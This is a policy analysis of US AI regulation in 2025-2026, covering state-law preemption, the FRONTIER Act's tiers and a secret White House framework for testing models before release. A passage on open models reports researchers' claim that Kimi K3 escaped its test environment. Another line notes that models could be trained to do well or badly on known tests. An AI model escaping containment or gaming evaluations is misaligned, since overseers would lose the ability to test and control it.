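In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models, systems or automated decisions systems", according to the text quoted by Axios (2025). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, defended the provision in committee.

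This proposal would have helped small companies far more than the narrower ones that followed, because it covered Colorado's act as well as laws on frontier models. It was also harder to defend, because it offered no federal rules in place of the state ones and would have blocked laws unrelated to startups' costs, such as those against AI imitations of musicians. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

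Supporters tried again that winter through the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that they gave up this time too, and that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial".

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the Constitution already limits what states can do. It gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not burden that trade too heavily. Under the usual test, a law that treats local and outside companies alike is valid unless its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The firm wanted states to police harmful conduct within their borders and leave the regulation of model development to Congress. It argued that startups would suffer most if every state regulated a national market.

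This would be a hard case to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers who bore the cost were in other states. The argument is also weaker against a law that requires a safety plan from a few companies with $500 million in revenue than it would be against one that made thousands of small companies in other states write impact assessments, because the burden on interstate trade is smaller. The revenue threshold that protects startups therefore probably also makes the law easier to defend in court. President Trump nevertheless took up the argument in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws.

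The practical complaint continued alongside the legal one. It came from the Little Tech Association, whose name uses Andreessen Horowitz's label for startups, and from startup founders at an Axios event in June 2026.

### Which state laws a startup would escape

Preemption helps a startup only if it removes laws that apply to the startup. The table uses the example of a company with ten employees and $1 million in revenue that builds products on other developers' models. It shows which state laws the company would have to follow and how the two federal proposals of 2026 would affect those laws.

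| State law | Applies to the startup? | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | No | Overridden | Mostly overridden |
| California's AB 2013, on training-data summaries | Yes, if it releases or substantially modifies a generative model | Overridden | Apparently kept |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Yes, if it sells or uses such software | Probably kept | Kept |
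| California's rules on automated decisions | Usually not, because of its low revenue | Probably kept | Kept |
| Illinois's rules on AI in hiring | Yes, if it uses AI to hire there | Kept | Kept |
| State laws on companion chatbots | Yes, if it offers one | Kept | Kept |

Overriding the frontier laws would save this company nothing because they don't apply to it. The laws that do apply mostly cover how people use AI, and both proposals leave those to the states. In *US Federal*, its analysis of the June draft, the law firm DLA Piper expected many state laws to remain unaffected, including those on companion bots and commercial chatbots.

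The main exception is AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data and does not exempt small companies. The June draft would have removed that duty, but the FRONTIER Act would apparently leave it in place because it overrides only rules about catastrophic risk. The sponsors made their bill less useful to startups by narrowing the preemption.

The table describes the startup as it is today, but many founders are planning for a much larger company. A lab that hopes to train a 10^26 FLOP model in two years has to design its security and record-keeping before any frontier law applies to it. It also has to guess what those laws will require by then, since California's AB 1 would lower the state's threshold to 10^25. A single federal definition would make this planning easier. This is the best small-company argument for overriding the frontier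 laws, but it applies only to the few startups that intend to train frontier models.

Even an exempt company has to find out that it is exempt. If a lawyer charging $500 an hour spent five hours on each of fifty state laws, a startup would pay $125,000 to learn that none applied. For the three frontier laws, the same review would cost $7,500, and probably less because their definitions are so similar. The complaint about differing definitions is therefore exaggerated as a description of frontier law in 2026, but it is a fair warning because the cost would grow if more states wrote their own versions.

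### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Some lighter duties started at $50 million in revenue.

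The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office wrote in a document that the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, but Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would have let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards.

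Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group was already running ads in Massachusetts against a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

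LawAI, a legal research group, considered the draft FRONTIER Act the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but advised Congress not to pass it as written. The group wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described opposition from industry, labour and civil society.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires

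The sponsors took the frontier provisions out of the draft, rewrote them and introduced them on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The act applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. It divides these companies into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and companies in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

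| Tier | Size test over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the Commerce Department |
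| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a federally licensed organisation to assess its safety continuously and report at least every six months |

The $50 million revenue test is more than ten times stricter than California's $500 million a year, because $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year. But startups are protected because a company must also spend $1 billion on AI to reach the second tier. A company with $60 million in annual sales and $20 million in annual AI spending would meet the revenue test within a year but stay far below the spending threshold.

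These tiers would change which companies have the heavier duties. The research lab from the comparison with Anthropic's framework, with $20 million in annual sales and $2 billion in annual AI spending, has only light duties in California. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would become a large frontier developer in its third year, when its total sales passed $50 million. The bill would therefore partly address safety advocates' complaint about powerful labs with few customers. A lab with no sales would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, because it would have to meet both the sales and spending parts of the test to move up.

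By contrast, a software company with $600 million in annual revenue and $200 million in annual AI spending would have lighter duties under the federal bill than under California's law if it trained one model just above 10^26 FLOP. California's full duties would apply to it, but the federal bill would place it in the lowest tier because its AI spending over three years would total only $600 million. Successful mid-sized firms like this one, rather than startups with ten employees, would be among the companies that gain most from preemption.

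### Is it only "a handful of companies"?

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, said in their joint announcement that the bill focused "only on the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). He added that smaller innovators could spend their time building technology instead of dealing with federal red tape. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

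"Handful" fairly describes the top tier, since few companies spend $10 billion on AI over three years. It probably fits the middle tier too. The lowest tier has no size test, so its membership will grow as computing becomes cheaper.

The lowest tier carries modest duties but potentially large penalties. Any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A small lab that published a required report 30 days late could in theory owe $30 million. A court would surely impose far less, but the fines in California's and New York's frontier laws do not apply to such a lab.

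The bill's treatment of fine-tuning is a more serious problem for startups. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and the count includes the original training run as well as later modifications. On one reading, the startup in the SB 53 example, which spent $139,000 fine-tuning another company's open model, has therefore trained a frontier model and must publish a report on it. California's law more clearly implies that the startup has not trained a frontier model and need not publish a report.

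The sponsors almost certainly didn't intend to cover that startup, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) doesn't make clear whether it is covered. The summary describes a frontier developer as any entity that has trained such a model, "counting the original training run and any subsequent substantial modification". Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says only a developer's own computing counts. Without that sentence, whether Franklin's assurance to smaller innovators holds depends on how a court interprets the definition.

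The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike Anthropic's later draft, it doesn't require the government to persuade a court first. This power covers frontier developers of every size, and anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model. An independent startup that had fine-tuned a copy would be bound only if it knew of the order and acted together with the developer, but it could still lose access to a closed model it had built its product on.

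On thresholds, the bill is more favorable to small companies than any of the state laws. A new Commerce Department official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could never lower them, and would have to consider an increase at least every two years. Only Congress could lower them, so founders would not need to worry that officials will extend a rule to them. The drawback is that the department could not add cheaper models if they became dangerous. The bill requires the official to set thresholds that include every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk, but an official who can only raise thresholds cannot fully meet that requirement.

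### What states could still do

The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on public disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting by developers, but only where those rules concern catastrophic risk. Its section-by-section summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, set rules for their own purchases and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers. California's protection for employees who report dangers would apparently survive, since it falls outside those three areas.

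This preemption is much narrower than the June draft's, but it has no end date, whereas the draft's expired after three years. The bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" but doesn't define "new". California could therefore argue that SB 53's duties aren't new because they predate the federal law. The sponsors' summary makes clear that they mean to override SB 53, but a judge might give more weight to the bill's text.

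State attorneys general could ask to receive developers' reports, and could then sue over violations of the federal rules. This would preserve some state enforcement without giving companies fifty sets of standards to follow. But states could no longer add stronger requirements, as Illinois did when it added audits to California's model. The federal bill now includes audits too, so state experiments have already influenced it.

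### Definitions that move with the technology

OpenAI, which published a blueprint for federal rules in June 2026, has said that a national framework should not entrench incumbents. The FRONTIER Act's tiers fit that aim reasonably well, because the most expensive duties fall on companies as large as OpenAI. But Congress can't determine from that principle alone where to put a threshold or how to keep it from going out of date.

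The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, proposed to solve the second problem with a definition that changes as AI does. Its paper *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* argues that the 10^26 FLOP threshold has no strong technical basis. No model had reached the threshold when President Biden's order adopted it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and hundreds more models may do so by 2030. The think tank wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly.

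Small developers would gain if the definition kept up with progress, because a model that had become ordinary would no longer carry frontier duties. But they would lose certainty, because an investor deciding whether to fund a two-year project would have to guess the definition at the project's end. The think tank also wants the federal centre to consult the private sector, and large companies can spare far more people for that than startups can.

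The proposal aims to limit the category to a relatively small number of models and to base it on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, but these goals may conflict. If a hundred models could help someone build a biological weapon, the centre would have to regulate all hundred or leave out some dangerous ones. Kumar and Manning's idea of covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run has the same weakness, since a dangerous model does not become safe when a larger one appears.

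The FRONTIER Act's spending test spares startups part of this difficulty, even if the technical definition changes. A definition of "frontier model" that is updated over time would work better alongside a spending test than in place of one.

### Support, opposition and the new Congress

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called it "not perfect" but wanted a bill that this Congress could pass and the president would sign. Peters said that researchers, experts and civil society groups had helped improve the June draft. The narrower preemption addressed one of LawAI's main criticisms. But it would still stop states from setting stronger rules on catastrophic risk, which was Carson's central objection.

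The critics Roll Call quoted in June spoke about states' powers and public safety, not startups. Even so, Franklin's statement shows that the sponsors expected the objection that their bill would hurt small developers. Groups that usually raise this objection had less reason to do so here, because many had spent two years asking for a national law. David Sacks raised it against Anthropic's draft in October, but that draft's compute threshold was a tenth of the bill's.

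The bill went to the House energy and commerce committee and the House science committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate AI safety bill, LaCasse reported that month in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

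Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before then, it will expire and have to be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. The patchwork will probably survive even if a version of the FRONTIER Act passes, since the Act would leave most of those laws in place.

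Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as an opportunity for light regulation that both sides can accept. The two parties would have to agree on how much state power to give up and what federal protection to provide in return. An exemption for startups should be easier to agree on, since members of both parties have already endorsed one. A new version of the bill would also let them correct the wording on fine-tuning.

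## The White House's exemption for American open-weight models

In August 2026 the White House briefed AI companies on a framework for letting the government test their most capable models before release. According to people familiar with it, the framework covers only closed models and exempts every open-weight model from an American company. The exemption helps the many startups that build on open-weight models, but it also helps Nvidia. The White House kept the framework secret, so most small developers could not read the exemption.

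### From studying open weights to testing closed models

The federal government had examined open weights two years earlier. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report President Biden had requested in his 2023 order on AI. The NTIA tried to judge how much danger open weights add beyond what closed models, search engines and other technology already pose. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it advised the government to monitor the models and be ready to act.

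The Trump administration was at first more skeptical of AI rules. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Officials changed their minds in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved so good at exploiting security holes that they considered it a national security risk. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models.

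*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to set up a testing process and a voluntary framework. The process uses classified benchmarks to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

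Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The order creates no mandatory licence and does not mention open weights or developer size.

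### Which models the framework covers

Officials went over the finished framework with leading AI companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that, under the framework, the government asks to review a model only if it is closed, American and "state-of-the-art" at cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks. Public benchmarks of this kind typically give a model programs with known flaws and count how many of the flaws it can find or exploit. Developers can't run the government's classified version themselves.

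They may also disagree with the government about what state-of-the-art means. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that officials had not clearly defined either that term or "national-security risk" (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A compute threshold, by contrast, lets a developer estimate before training whether a rule will apply. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX, which owns xAI. If they are right, the capability test already leaves out almost every startup, even without an exemption for open weights.

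Submitting a model is voluntary, but industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety problems emerged later. Submitting also has drawbacks. Nolan reports that companies were to hand over models close to launch, and that their own employees might have limited access to a model while officials tested it.

The White House has not publicly explained why it exempted open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an administration trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race to China. It also notes that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones.

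That gap in capability is a poor reason for an exemption. The framework already excludes models that fall short of the state of the art, so the exemption matters only when an open model reaches the frontier, which is when a test would be most useful. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relayed American reports that an exempt open model might face review after a breakthrough in capability. But someone would have to notice the breakthrough before the developer published the parameters, and without a review the government would mostly depend on the developer to report it.

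### The letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and 270 others

Eleven days before the briefing, Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It asked policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also asked them not to treat distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as theft in itself.

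The request about distillation came during a dispute over Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy a rival's capabilities. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune that the letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. The software developer Simon Willison thought the letter was clearly meant to counter any government move to ban or limit open models (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

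The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed later. The final list of more than 270 names also includes Amazon, Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, the American Innovators Network and many small companies, but not Anthropic.

Several of the largest signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Shepard notes that wider use of those models could increase its sales. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. The letter could still be right about startups, which may want the same policy for different reasons.

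It is hard to tell whether the letter produced the exemption. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump the week before the briefing, and that Nvidia staff attended the briefing. But the administration had promoted open models in its AI Action Plan a year earlier, so it may have needed little persuading. The letter also contained no request for an exemption from testing. It praised open models partly because outsiders can subject them to "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation".

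### The case for the exemption

The best technical argument for the exemption is that the developer of an open model has few options if a test goes badly. The developer of a closed model can still release it with safeguards or only to selected customers. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its developer must retrain it, keep it closed or publish it despite the bad result. A government review would therefore be close to a decision on whether the developer may publish the model at all, even if nobody called it a licence.

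By exempting large publishers such as Nvidia, the White House also protected the supply of models that startups build on. A size test can't do this, because if legal risk led Nvidia to stop publishing its models, startups that use them would suffer even if they were exempt themselves. They would lose the ability, described in the letter, to build on an advanced model without training one or "paying frontier-model prices for every task".

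How much the exemption helps a developer depends on how much of a burden the review would have been. A 30-day wait would probably not stop Nvidia from publishing a model, but it would be harder on a startup. A company with $30 million in the bank that spends $3 million a month would use up a tenth of its money while it waited. But only a startup whose model was among the best in the world at hacking would have to wait.

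Supporters can also point out that Chinese open models are available anyway. If anyone can download Kimi K3, reviewing a weaker American model does little for security, and delaying it may lead startups to build on the Chinese one. The NTIA used the same reasoning when it compared the danger of open weights with what was already available. The argument holds only for American models that are no more dangerous than the Chinese ones. It would not justify skipping the test for an American model that was about to become the best hacking model anyone could download.

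### The case against it

The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Critics of the exemption think this makes testing before release more important for open models than for closed ones, which a developer can withdraw.

Giving trusted partners early access would arguably also be more useful for open models. According to the letter, defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. Under the framework, a bank or a power company could use a closed model to find and fix its security holes before the public gets access. When a developer publishes an open model without early access for partners, attackers and defenders get it on the same day.

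Tech Policy Press published an article arguing that the review should include open models. The article acknowledged that some of the most disturbing incidents had involved closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but noted that Kimi K3, an open model, had also escaped its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers. Kimi K3 did not break into anyone else's systems. One escape is weak evidence of how often open models misbehave, but there is no obvious reason why publishing a model's parameters would make it behave better.

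However, Kimi K3 is a poor example of what the exemption changed. The framework's request covers only American models, and a Chinese company would be very unlikely to volunteer its model to the NSA. Nolan observes that the framework leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Ending the exemption for American companies would not bring those models under the framework.

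### Open and small are different things

Whether a model is open depends on how its developer releases it, not on the developer's size, as measured by revenue or staff. The table shows how the reported framework would treat four developers and whether each would count as large under the $500 million revenue test in California's SB 53. The third row is hypothetical.

| Developer and model | White House framework | Over $500 million in revenue? |
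|---|---|---|
| Ten-person startup, open-weight model | Exempt | No |
| Nvidia, open-weight model | Exempt | Yes |
| Small lab, closed model that is state-of-the-art at hacking | Asked to submit | No |
| Anthropic, closed model that is state-of-the-art at hacking | Asked to submit | Yes |

Nvidia had revenue of $130.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, about 260 times California's threshold. It gets the same exemption as the ten-person startup, while the small lab in the third row gets none. Few such labs exist today, but one that caught up with the leaders would be the kind of new competitor that Andreessen Horowitz said regulation would hold back.

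Large companies can also switch between open and closed models. Meta became known in AI for its open Llama models, but its Muse Spark 1.1 is closed. A company could in principle avoid a review by publishing a model's parameters. Few would give away an expensive product to save 30 days, but a company that makes its money from chips or cloud computing would give up much less by doing so.

The EU deals with this problem by withdrawing its open-source relief from models above 10^25 FLOP, while California's age-signal law has a licence-based exemption that large companies might try to claim. The White House could have limited its exemption to developers below a revenue threshold, which would have kept the help for startups while still allowing tests of powerful open models from large companies. The supply problem would have remained, since the large publishers would again face a review. But a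 voluntary test is a far smaller burden than the liability that open-source developers feared under SB 1047.

### A rule that small developers could not read

The administration briefed companies on the framework privately and did not publish it. Axios reported that companies without an invitation remained uninformed. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to release the text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says they argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs. It also relays a report that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings. Nvidia, which publishes open models, was included, so size seems to explain the exclusions better than openness does.

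This revived the charge that regulation favours incumbents, although the framework puts its direct burden on them. A small developer could still lose. Semafor noted that companies without a briefing might face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. A security startup that is not a trusted partner might get a new model weeks after a larger competitor. Some people in the industry told Nolan that the exemption itself could hurt open-weight developers, because customers might prefer a closed model that looked "government-approved". That is plausible, because websites kept their largest suppliers when the GDPR made them nervous. Open-weight companies did not know whether they could voluntarily submit a model to get the same approval.

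The test questions should stay secret, because developers who knew them could train their models to do well or badly on them, and the questions might reveal weaknesses in real systems. But the order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking. The White House could publish the definition of a covered model, the exemption and the steps for submitting a model without releasing the tests. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the trusted partners or even which companies had been invited.

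The public had already lost another source of information. In June, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests models, to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Free government reports are more useful to a startup choosing which model to build on than to a large lab, which can test a rival's model itself.

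### Written rules or case-by-case decisions

Before the framework existed, the administration intervened in individual releases. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, cites a June Politico report in which executives at frontier AI companies called this approach more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. By then the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. Many in the industry had supported Trump because he promised to leave AI alone.

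The executives spoke for companies that any frontier law would cover, and they had an interest in ending the interventions. But their complaint also applies to small companies. A founder can read a law with a revenue threshold and see that it doesn't apply, but can't know in advance what officials will decide. Large companies can also call someone at the White House, which most startups can't do.

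The August framework only partly solved this problem. Invited companies received a procedure whose central terms were open to interpretation, while everyone else had to rely on press reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes most AI regulation, told Fortune that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public. Although they disagree about how much regulation AI needs, either could have made the same argument for publishing the rules.

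### The September accord and after

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and all but Anthropic had signed the open-weight letter. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main subjects as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the launch, Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

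Unlike the August framework, which applies to individual models, the accord applies to companies. Nvidia's open models are exempt from the framework's tests, but Nvidia has now promised controls and audits. Small developers did not sign the accord, so they made no such promises. The accord therefore separates large companies from small ones better than the framework does, but auditing a company's procedures can't replace testing a model that nobody can recall after its release.

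The accord did not settle the questions about the framework. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the administration still had not released the framework, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security. The omission is odd for an administration that treats open models as part of its competition with China, but it doesn't affect the exemption.

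According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight under the voluntary accord, and the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. A voluntary accord covers the companies that sign it, but a binding one would need to define which companies it covers, in terms small developers can understand.
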